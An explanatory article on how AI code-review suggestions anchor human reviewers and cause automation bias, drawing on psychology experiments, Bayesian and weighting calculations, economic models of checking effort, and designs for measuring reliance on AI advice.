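# How AI Tool Suggestions Shape Expert Judgement: Anchoring and Automation Bias in Code Review and Other Expert Work

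## What code review, anchoring and automation bias are

Programmers, radiologists and other experts now often decide a case with an AI tool's opinion already on the screen. The opinion can help, because the tool may have found something the expert missed. It can also lead the expert to a wrong answer, or make them less likely to look for problems the tool did not mention. Psychologists call these harmful influences anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring occurs when a value or suggestion seen earlier affects a later judgement more than the information in it justifies. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a tool's output over contrary evidence, or to rely on it instead of looking for evidence oneself. Both ideas are decades older than AI code review tools.

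### How a code review runs

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed code change before the project accepts it. The practice grew out of code inspection, a formal meeting with assigned roles, but is much lighter. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. The code's author opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes submitted for review and merging into the shared code. The author or software picks one or more reviewers, who read the changes and comment on particular lines. The author responds and revises the code, and the reviewers then accept the change, reject it or wait for another round.

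Suppose an online shop sends its card charges to an outside payment service. When the service is overloaded, it replies "too many requests" and usually says how long to wait. A programmer writes a change that makes the shop's program retry after such a reply, and opens a pull request. Shortly afterwards, an AI tool comments that the program could retry forever if the reply doesn't give a waiting time, so the programmer should limit the number of attempts. A colleague reads the code and the comment, agrees, and asks for the limit. The programmer adds it, and the colleague approves the change. The shop is invented, but the AI comment is based on a sample in GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (2026). GitHub is a website where programmers store and review code, and Copilot is its AI assistant. Like most such tools, Copilot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model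 that is trained on text and can write prose and code.

Copilot usually finishes a review in less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub's documentation, so a human reviewer will often find its comments waiting, as in the example. By default, those comments do not count towards the approvals that a project requires before merging. Since September 2026, however, every Copilot review has also included an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, and organisations can choose to let Copilot give approvals itself, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced. Even where that option is off, the reviewer now sees an overall verdict as well as comments on single lines.

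In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. Finding defects was the main motive for reviewing code, but the reviews dealt with defects less than people expected. They also spread knowledge of the code and kept the team aware of changes. Much of code review concerns maintainability, meaning how easily someone else can understand and alter the code later. This complicates studies of AI influence. Researchers can plant a defect in a program and count who finds it, but judgements about maintainability are harder to score because competent reviewers may disagree about, for example, whether a function is too long.

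AI comments are now common in code review. By March 2026, Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company, and 93% had seen a review bot's comment on a change they were reviewing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at another large software company, which had told its developers to double their output, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

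Sometimes an AI tool reviews code that another AI program wrote. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own, and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The count is a lower bound, and the percentage applies only to activity traceable to an AI tool by its signature. Most of the data are from 2025, when the practice was just beginning to spread. The number of agent-written pull requests with an AI review rose from under 100 in the first quarter to more than 80,000 in the third.

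### Anchoring

People often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, argued that people typically adjust too little, so different starting points lead to different estimates. They called this effect anchoring. In their demonstration, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

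The starting values were 55 points apart and the estimates were 20 points apart, a bit more than a third as much. The experiment is clean because a spin of the wheel carries no information about the United Nations and the participants watched it happen, so any movement towards the number counts as error.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished thinking. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward by too little. Anchoring could similarly work against a tool if a reviewer reads the code alone, decides that it is fine, and then gives too little weight to a correct comment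 from the tool.

In the payment example, suppose the tool labels the endless loop "low severity". A reviewer who would otherwise have called it serious may choose a rating in between. This is close to the 1974 experiments, since severity is a scale and the label marks a point on it. A verdict such as "ready to approve" is less similar because it has no obvious scale to adjust along. The wider use of "anchoring" covers both cases, but the 1974 results are direct evidence only for numbers.

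### Automation bias

Research on automation bias began with aids for pilots and other operators, not with code. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked on it for several years with Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on that work, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, people follow the aid's instruction without checking other information, or even though other information contradicts it.

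Both errors can happen in the payment example. Suppose the new code also retries after a lost connection, when the service may already have taken the money, so some customers pay twice. The tool posts nothing about this. Working alone, the reviewer would have traced the path of a failed charge. Instead, they see that the author has dealt with the tool's one comment and approve the code, which is an omission error. Now suppose the tool comments that a line rounding each charge to whole cents is redundant and proposes deleting it. The line is needed because the payment service rejects fractions of a cent, which the reviewer could check in documentation one click away. A reviewer who endorses the deletion makes a commission error.

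A reviewer can make that second mistake by never opening the documentation, or by opening it and trusting the tool anyway. Skitka devoted three of the report's five studies largely to telling these two causes apart, using written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant in which people could see the automated information and the other information equally well. The difference matters because putting the contrary evidence in plain view helps a reviewer who never looked, but does little for one who looked and discounted it.

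Omission errors are easy to make when a tool often posts no comments, because an empty review looks the same whether the code is clean or the tool has missed something. Copilot posts no comments in 29% of its reviews, which GitHub presents as a strength because needless comments waste attention.

Skitka's first study measured both errors. Eighty undergraduates performed a simulated flying task on a computer, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate, but these students still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions,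 and only one student followed none.

Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided group. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the other twelve. At those rates, the aid would have done net harm if it had gone wrong on more than roughly one event in five, assuming that students kept trusting it as much, which they might well not have. A tool can therefore cause automation bias and still improve overall results, but whether it does depends heavily on how often it is wrong. The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task, so the numbers do not carry over to experienced programmers.

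### Complacency and confirmation bias

In research on automation, complacency means failing to monitor a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found that it arises when people's own tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It occurred in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. A reviewer with twelve pull requests waiting who has stopped checking whether the tool examined every file is complacent in this sense.

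Automation bias affects what a reviewer concludes from a tool's output, and it can occur even when the reviewer has only one pull request and plenty of time to read it. It overlaps most with automation complacency in omission errors, where a reviewer misses a defect that the tool didn't flag. The reviewer may have failed to check for problems the tool could miss, or may have wrongly taken the lack of a warning to mean the code was sound. Earlier researchers had mostly treated complacency and bias separately, and Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain both.

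Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. That belief may well come from the tool, as when a reviewer reads that a line is redundant and then looks for reasons why it is. In that case, confirmation bias strengthens automation bias. But a reviewer who has already decided that the code is sound may dismiss a correct warning. This is underreliance, the rejection of advice that the reviewer should have followed.

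### Human review as a safeguard

This matters because many organisations rely on a human reader to catch the machine's mistakes. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from Debian, a large open-source project, and OWASP, a software security organisation, that require a human to review every pull request. (They also cite a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review.) If the tool's comments influence what the human notices, the human's check is less independent of the tool's than it appears.

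The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. This duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Annex III does not list code review, so an ordinary review tool will probably fall outside the article even then. Under a more general duty that already applies, organisations that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support their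 staff's AI literacy, which they had to ensure before the amendment.

Knowing that an aid makes mistakes may be only weak protection against following it when it is wrong. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid made mistakes and overestimated how many, putting its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. Most of them still followed it when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate.

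### Why a changed verdict is hard to read

The reviewer of the payment code might be about to approve it, then read the tool's warning about the endless loop and ask for changes instead. They may have followed the loop through, seen that it could run forever, and learned something, or they may have taken the tool's word for it. Either way, the review record contains the same intended approval, comment and request for changes.

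Knowing whether the tool was right also does not show whether the reviewer relied on it sensibly. Following a correct comment blindly can be a bad habit despite the good result, and it can be reasonable to follow a comment that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a tool's objections are correct nine times in ten and checking each one would take an hour. A busy reviewer who accepts them all will sometimes block sound code, and each of those cases looks like a commission error when viewed alone. Ignoring the tool might still have been a worse policy.

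Tversky and Kahneman could count any influence from their wheel of fortune as excessive, because the right amount was zero. A competent tool's comment should have some influence, and the right amount depends on the tool's record, the reviewer's own skill and the effort of checking. A formal test for excessive influence therefore has to compare how much the reviewer's judgement changed with how much the advice justified changing it.

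## When following a tool's advice is rational and when it is bias

Statistics shows exactly how far advice should move someone's judgement when the advice is a number or a flag that is either present or absent. Most review comments contain more information than that, but these simple cases give "too much influence" a definite meaning.

### Advice in the form of a number

Suppose a reviewer and a tool each estimate how many hours it will take to test a change. Neither guesses too high or too low on average, and their errors are independent. The best weighted average of the two estimates then depends only on their error variances, a variance being the average squared error:

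weight on the tool's estimate = reviewer's variance ÷ (reviewer's variance + tool's variance)

If the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 10 hours and the tool's errors have a standard deviation of 5 hours, the variances are 100 and 25, and the tool's estimate gets a weight of 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. A reviewer who first estimated 60 hours and then sees the tool's estimate of 40 should settle on 44.

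That weighting leaves errors with a standard deviation of about 4.5 hours, slightly better than the tool alone, though it may look like surrender. Weighting the two estimates equally would give 5.6 hours, worse than the tool alone. With these numbers, adding the reviewer's own estimate improves on the tool's only if the tool gets more than 0.6 of the weight.

People in experiments usually move less than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets in which people made an estimate, saw someone else's and then revised their own. On average they moved 32% of the way towards the advice when its source was described as poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it was good. Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational amount, but that is right only when the person and the source are equally accurate,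 so the averages alone don't show how far people fell short.

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by calculating the best possible answer on every trial. Its 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then answered again. They gave better advisers more weight but still not enough, and they did especially badly with the best ones. The problem persisted even when participants were told how good they and the adviser were. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task with coloured pixels and found that simple averaging best described most people's behaviour. So people do not automatically defer too much to a machine's advice. However, both studies tested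 quick perceptual judgements, and participants always gave their own answer before seeing the advice.

The best weights change when the reviewer's errors are correlated with the tool's. Nisius (2014), in *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, works through the case of two unbiased measurements. The weight on the less precise one, here the reviewer's, is (1 − ρz) ÷ (1 − 2ρz + z²), where ρ is the correlation between the errors and z is the larger standard deviation divided by the smaller. In the testing example, z is 2. With no correlation, the reviewer's weight is 0.2, as before. At a correlation of 0.5, it is zero, so the reviewer's estimate adds nothing. At 0.8, it is −1/3, and the best estimate is about 33 hours, which is further from the reviewer's 60 than the tool's 40 is.

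The negative weight makes sense because, when errors are so strongly correlated, the less precise source tends to make the same error on a larger scale. If the reviewer's estimate is well above the tool's, the tool's is probably too high as well. The two might share errors because both relied on an outdated code comment, or because the reviewer saw the tool's number before making an estimate. In practice, nobody knows the correlation exactly. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) notes that weights based only on each source's own record ignore shared errors, that a limited set of past projects gives a poor estimate of those errors, and that negative weights can be unstable.

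### Flags and silence

For a yes-or-no verdict, the standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a defect after the reviewer learns whether the tool flagged the code. Suppose a reviewer has read a change and thinks it 30% likely to contain a defect. The tool flags 60% of defective changes and 20% of clean ones. Out of 100 changes like this one, the expected counts are:

| | Defective | Clean | Total |
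|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the change | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| Tool stays silent | 12 | 56 | 68 |

A flag therefore raises the probability of a defect from 30% to 18 in 32, or about 56%. The absence of a flag lowers it to 12 in 68, or about 18%. A reviewer who treats the absence of a flag as proof of safety acts as if that 18% were zero and commits the omission error, approving 12 of the 30 defective changes.

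The right action also depends on the stakes. If a change has an 18% chance of containing a defect, blocking it makes sense when letting a defect through is more than about five times as bad as blocking sound code. The reviewer might reasonably approve a change to a help page but keep reading one that charges customers' cards, even though the tool flagged neither.

The calculation assumes that the flag is new evidence. If the reviewer's 30% already reflects a suspicious loop, and the tool flags the change only because it contains that loop, then raising the estimate to 56% counts the loop twice. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar assumption of independence in its model of AI advice, and represents biases as distortions of Bayes' rule. It defines anchoring as giving the advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, and confirmation bias as giving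 too much weight to the prior belief. In this example, the tool flags defective code three times as often as clean code, so a flag should multiply the odds of a defect by three. A reviewer who gave the flag double weight would multiply the odds by three twice, and end up at 79% instead of 56%.

A reviewer can also rely on a tool to the right degree but in the wrong cases. Suppose a reviewer and a tool disagree about 100 changes, the tool is right about 70 of them, and a perfect reader of the code could tell which 70. A reviewer who accepts the tool's advice on 70 changes picked at random will be right about only 58 on average, fewer than if they had always followed it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the loss from relying on a tool too much or too little from the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. They criticise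 the usual practice of labelling every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, because it leads to a contradiction in experiments where people with a tool do worse than the tool alone. Their worse performance suggests they should have followed the tool more, yet most of their losses come from accepting its mistakes, which this practice counts as overreliance. In such cases, people may need help telling good advice from bad more than they need a warning to trust the tool less.

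### Why people might miss the standard

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, and they predict different mistakes.

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. In later versions of this explanation, people move away from the anchor until they reach a value that seems plausible, and stop there, short of the true value. If so, people should adjust more when they have more time or when errors carry larger penalties. In two experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted more when the penalty for errors was larger, and less when the penalty for taking time was larger. Rastogi and colleagues found that people given more time were less likely to stay with an AI's prediction. The details of the mechanism are in dispute, however. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move steadily in one direction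 from an anchor, and recommends discarding the current version of the model.

The anchoring effect itself is less in doubt. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results and finds that high and low anchors push estimates apart by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. The effect stays large after correcting for unpublished null results, but it is weak or absent when people see a number and aren't asked to compare it with anything. A severity label that a reviewer has to confirm or change should therefore influence their judgement more than a stray number elsewhere on the page.

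In selective recall, a suggestion brings to mind evidence that fits it. *Anchoring Revisited* gives the example of asking people whether Germany's average annual temperature is above or below 20°C. They consider whether it is 20°C and recall information consistent with that figure. If a tool's comment affects a reviewer in the same way, extra time may not help, because the reviewer could spend it finding more reasons to agree with the tool. Asking for a reason why the tool might be wrong should work better. Unlike insufficient adjustment, selective recall needs no numerical scale, so it also applies to verdicts such as "ready to approve".

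A tool can also change where the reviewer looks. If its comments draw attention to particular lines, reviewers should miss more defects elsewhere, even when every comment is correct and they are sceptical of the tool. Experimenters can test this by tracking eye movements. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), which concerns AI models that leave out important findings because their instructions directed them to something else, argues that these omissions and human lapses of attention compound each other. In the example above, the tool misses 12 defects. A reviewer who finds half of them leaves six, but if the lack of comments makes the reviewer search less carefully and find only a quarter, nine remain.

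Reviewers could also miss some of the same problems because they stop searching early. Once the tool has pointed out one problem, a reviewer may feel that the review has done its job. If reviewers are stopping early, they should spend less time reading and mostly miss problems in whatever they would have read last. If the tool's comments only redirect their attention, they may read for just as long.

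The most familiar explanation is that people tend to follow automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) take this idea from research of the early 1990s. If it is right, people should rely more on a tool when they think it has a better record. But Skitka's students followed their aid's wrong instructions even though they underrated its reliability, and Love and colleagues cite several experiments in which people's stated trust poorly predicted their behaviour. Trust probably matters, but reviewers' answers to a questionnaire about it are weak evidence of what they will do.

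Responsibility may also become diffuse, with each person doing less because others share the job. A reviewer might skim a change because the tool has already read it or because a second reviewer will. If so, each reviewer would check less as the number of checkers grows, even if the tool is no more accurate, and would check more when one named person has to answer for the result.

### Checking as a cost

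Another explanation starts from the price of verification. On this account, people check advice when checking is cheap compared with the loss it is likely to prevent:

cost of checking < chance that the tool is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × cost of the error

Suppose a tool marks changes as ready to approve and is wrong 10% of the time. A careful reading would find 70% of the defects the tool missed, and each defect that gets through takes 20 hours to repair. The reading then saves an average of 1.4 hours of repair per change, so it is worthwhile if it takes one hour. If a better tool is wrong only 2% of the time, the reading saves about 17 minutes and is no longer worth an hour. A reviewer who skips it in that case is trusting the tool no more than its error rate justifies.

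Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explaining the AI's answers did not reduce how often people accepted wrong ones. In harder mazes it did, which fits the theory because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or a correct answer paid more. Mazes are a favourable case because anyone can trace a proposed path to see whether it reaches the exit. An explanation of why a program is secure may take as long to check as the program itself.

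The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Participants with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer, so effort was not the only influence. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who received lower-quality AI advice spent more time on each CV and were less likely to automatically pick the candidate the AI recommended.

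If vigilance depends on how often a tool fails, it becomes more expensive to maintain as the tool improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a worker who earns a reward for each correct output and can either submit the tool's answer or put effort into checking it. Effort changes the result only when the tool is wrong, so the expected return on effort is proportional to the tool's error rate. When that rate halves, the employer has to double the reward to get the same effort. More elaborate pay schemes slow this increase, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the required pay still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

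Their remedy is to plant errors in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus for catching them. The return on checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, no matter how good the tool is. In code review, this would mean inserting some false "ready to approve" verdicts and making sure none of the faulty changes reached customers.

### Sensible economy or bias

These models support a charitable view of automation bias, in which even a sensible policy for relying on a tool leads people to accept some of its mistakes. Lieder and colleagues suggest that even classic anchoring may reflect a reasonable tradeoff between speed and accuracy.

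The organisation is paying for the reviewer's own independent search, since it already has the tool's opinion. In Yin and colleagues' model, a worker who submits whatever the tool produces is exactly as accurate as the tool, so the organisation gets nothing for the wage. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that human oversight is meant to reduce the risks that AI poses. That purpose may fit better with people who correct a system too often than with those who correct it too rarely, although systematic overcorrection would also be a bias.

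Relying on a tool can be rational for a reviewer and still harm the organisation, because the two have different things at stake. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show this in *Delegation and Verification under AI* with the example of a fully rational worker who cannot spot the tool's errors. The worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and the tool 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the organisation, and doing the task by hand takes effort equivalent to 2 units. Handing the task to the tool lowers the worker's expected value from the task by 1.4 units but saves 2 units of effort, so the worker hands it over. The organisation loses 2.6 units in expected value and saves only 0.6, because it bears just 30% of the burden of effort.

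That worker's reasoning is sound, so a warning about automation bias would not help. More time for reviews or more credit for finding defects might help. Huang and colleagues also predict abrupt changes in delegation. In their model, a worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing, so a small difference in skill can separate someone who does every task by hand from someone who delegates them all.

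The weakness of the charitable view is that reviewers need to know how often the tool is wrong to make the calculation, and they find that out mainly by checking. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learn the truth about the AI only when they verify, while unchecked use gives them a noisier and overly favourable impression. Real reviewers are in a similar position when a defect they approved comes to light months later, or never. They may sensibly decide to stop checking, then not notice when an update to the tool makes that a bad decision.

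The economic explanation is also too easy to stretch, because almost any failure to check looks rational if one assumes that checking takes enough mental effort. It becomes convincing when researchers vary the effort or the reward and people's behaviour changes accordingly, as it did in the maze experiments. If people still follow wrong advice when the contrary evidence is in front of them, easy to understand and important to the result, "bias" describes their behaviour better than saving effort does.

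### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The formula for combining estimates weights each source by its accuracy and the errors it shares with other sources, regardless of whether it is a person or a machine. People often do care which it is, and researchers have described them giving machine advice both more and less weight than the formula would.

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is good. Love and colleagues describe the best-known evidence, in which Dietvorst and colleagues let participants base a forecast on their own judgement or an algorithm's. People lost more trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake than in a human who made the same mistake. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) adds that aversion can appear however well the algorithm performs, but is stronger after it fails.

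After a tool makes a mistake, it is rational to trust it less, but usually only slightly. If a tool has been right in 90 of 100 cases and then makes another error, its record falls from 90% to about 89%. A reviewer who stops reading its comments after that has overreacted, unless the mistake suggests that the tool is unreliable on a whole class of cases. A tool that confuses dollars with cents, for example, may deserve no trust on payment code and the same trust as before on everything else.

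Algorithm appreciation, a term from Jennifer Logg and colleagues, is the opposite tendency. People give the same advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. This differs from overreliance, because people can favor an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. That would happen if the best weight on some advice were 0.8, and people gave it 0.35 when they thought a colleague wrote it and 0.45 when they thought a tool did.

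The same tool can produce both aversion and appreciation. A reviewer who checks every comment will see the tool's mistakes and may come to discount its advice too heavily, while a colleague who accepts the comments without reading them sees few of those mistakes and has little reason to start checking.

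## How experiments separate anchoring from gains in accuracy

To measure how a tool's advice affected an expert's judgement, researchers need to know what the expert would have concluded without it. They can't observe this directly, because an expert can't review the same code for the first time both with and without the advice. Experiments therefore use substitutes for the unaided judgement, each with its own weaknesses.

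### Separate aided and unaided groups

One substitute is the judgement of other people working without the tool. Researchers randomly assign reviewers to work with or without it, and both groups review the same changes. Randomisation makes the groups similar on average, so a difference in accuracy too large to be chance is an effect of the tool. Skitka's flying experiment worked this way. The design suits code review because the aided reviewers can see the tool's comments from the start, as they would at work.

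If the researchers know which advice was wrong, they can also measure the harm it did. Suppose 30% of unaided reviewers approve a defective change, and 45% approve it when the tool labels it ready. The wrong verdict raised the error rate by a net 15 percentage points. It may have misled 20% of the reviewers and made another 5% suspicious enough to look harder and reject the change, but comparing the groups can't show which reviewers those were.

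Experts are also scarce and vary in skill. If each group has 20 reviewers whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 3 points. The researchers would then miss a real gain of 5 points more than half the time.

The result also depends on what the comparison group gets. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for problems in X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI tool's output with the image, and others saw it only after giving a provisional diagnosis. Both groups had the tool, so comparing them shows the effect of timing but not how much the tool helped.

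### Own judgement first, then advice

The judge-advisor paradigm uses the expert's own earlier answer as the substitute. A "judge" makes an estimate, sees an "advisor's" estimate, and then makes a final estimate. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* traces the method to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. The advisor used to be another person but is now often an AI tool. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty asked for a decision before showing the advice. Twenty used lay participants, so the method is much better established than its results for experts.

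This design records each time a person changes their answer after seeing advice. A change from wrong to right is a helpful switch, and a change from right to wrong is a harmful one, which medical papers often call an accepted negative consultation.

Asking for a first answer can change how people respond to the advice, though. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who had given a provisional diagnosis agreed with the tool less often, whether or not it was right, and they rarely revised their diagnosis. The judge-advisor design may therefore underestimate a tool's influence on reviewers who normally see its comments first. It could also exaggerate the tool's benefit if participants put little effort into an answer they know they can revise. Some people would also correct themselves on a second look without any advice, and a control group given only the second look would show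 how many.

### Two reviewers with the same score

The first verdict matters because people can agree with a tool without being influenced by it. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 changes, each either sound or defective, before seeing the tool's verdicts. The reviewer is right about 70 of them and the tool about 80, and their errors are independent. The expected counts are:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
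|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right at first | 56 | 14 |
| Reviewer wrong at first | 24 | 6 |

With only two possible verdicts, a reviewer who never looked at the tool would still agree with it on 62 changes, including 56 that both get right and 6 that both get wrong. The two disagree about the other 38. Switching to the tool's verdict would correct the reviewer's mistake on 24 of these and introduce a mistake on 14.

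Reviewer A always follows the tool, making all 24 helpful switches and all 14 harmful ones, for a final score of 80. Reviewer B is more selective, making 12 of the helpful switches and 2 of the harmful ones, and also scores 80. An experiment that reported only accuracy would show the same ten-point gain for both.

Now both reviewers move to a codebase where the tool is right about only 60 changes in 100, while they are still right about 70 on their own. There are now 18 possible helpful switches and 28 possible harmful ones. If their switching rates stay the same, A scores 60 and B scores 75:

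| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful switch rate | 100% | 50% |
| Harmful switch rate | 100% | 14% |
| Score when the tool is right about 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Score when the tool is right about 60 | 60 | 75 |

B's habits are better only with some tools. If the tool were right about 95 changes, A would score 95 and B only about 84. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often conflate how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. This is a mistake because reviewers can get equal scores while depending on the tool to very different degrees, as A and B did.

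### The share of wrong advice

The two codebases differ only in how often the tool is wrong, and that was enough to turn A's gain into a loss. When errors are independent and advice changes a verdict only where the two disagree, the change in accuracy is:

(helpful switch rate × chance that the reviewer is wrong × chance that the tool is right) − (harmful switch rate × chance that the reviewer is right × chance that the tool is wrong)

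By this formula, A benefits only if the tool is right more than 70% of the time, while B benefits if it is right more than 40% of the time.

Researchers often include more wrong advice than a tool would normally give, because rare mistakes would leave them too little to analyse. This can change whether the advice appears to raise or lower accuracy. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with a tool that was 86% accurate. They chose the test reviews so that its advice was right only half the time. Among participants who got the advice without an explanation, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after they saw it.

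These participants made about 30% of the possible helpful switches and 28% of the possible harmful ones. At those rates, advice that was right 86% of the time would have raised their accuracy by roughly 9 points, assuming their first answers were equally good whether the tool was right or wrong. They might well have behaved differently with a better tool, since people may check less when mistakes are rarer. Even so, separate results for right and wrong advice are much easier to apply to another tool than a single accuracy figure is.

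### Controlling which advice is wrong

A real tool's mistakes probably cluster in difficult cases, where reviewers also make more mistakes without the tool. If reviewers do badly when the tool is wrong, the difficulty of the cases may be part of the reason.

Researchers can remove this confound by randomly assigning reviewers of the same code change to see correct advice, wrong advice or none. Suppose 60% of unaided reviewers catch a particular defect, compared with 85% of those who get a correct warning and 45% of those who get a false all-clear. The warning raises the detection rate by 25 percentage points and the all-clear lowers it by 15. Difficulty can't explain either difference because all three groups review the same defect.

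Invented mistakes may not resemble real ones. People can easily reject a reversed verdict on an easy case, but an LLM's own mistake may come with a plausible argument. Rastogi and colleagues reversed eight correct predictions among 36, choosing cases of medium difficulty in which participants should have known enough to disagree. They limited the number because people might stop trusting a tool that was often obviously wrong. But every participant saw the same eight reversals, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have handled those cases if they had seen the correct predictions.

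Rastogi and colleagues had also told participants that the tool was 85% accurate, when only 58.3% of its predictions in the test were right. Some apparent overreliance in such an experiment may therefore be a sensible response to false information.

### Uninformative advice as a placebo

Researchers can also use advice that contains no information, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their wheel of fortune. They could toss a coin to label each change "ready to approve" or "not ready". A reviewer who is right about 70 changes out of 100 would disagree with about 50 of these labels. If the reviewer adopted the label in a fifth of those cases, 7 right answers would become wrong and 3 wrong answers would become right, so the number of right answers would fall to 66.

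Any tendency to follow random labels is clearly a bias if participants know the labels are random, but following some of them may be reasonable if participants think a competent tool produced them. In that case, the experiment measures the effect of that belief. Rastogi and colleagues cite research in which people trusted algorithms that gave random predictions but were described as accurate. An experiment could separate simple anchoring from misplaced trust by telling only some participants that the labels are random.

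A placebo can also replace just one part of the advice. In an experiment by Lai and Tan that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged hotel reviews with the help of AI verdicts, and some saw a random heatmap in place of a real explanation. This group accepted the verdicts more often than people who saw no explanation, but less often than people who saw a real heatmap. Part of the real heatmap's persuasive effect may therefore have come from the mere presence of an explanation. The group with the random heatmap was also more accurate than the group with no explanation. The AI was consistently better at the task than the people were, so anything that led them to follow it more, including a meaningless heatmap, would probably have raised their accuracy.

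### Advice that is always correct

Some experiments give only correct advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 455 people who answered personal finance questions, each with two good options. On the last two questions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. Among participants whose AI had given advice on every question, self-rated experts accepted these recommendations 38% of the time, and the others accepted them 73% of the time.

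When the first choice was poor, rejecting the advice was underreliance. When it was already good, switching made no difference to accuracy, so accepting the advice showed only a willingness to follow it. But an experiment with only correct advice can't detect overreliance, because someone who accepts everything without reading it gets a perfect score. Such an arm is more useful alongside arms with wrong advice and no advice, where it shows how much good advice can help.

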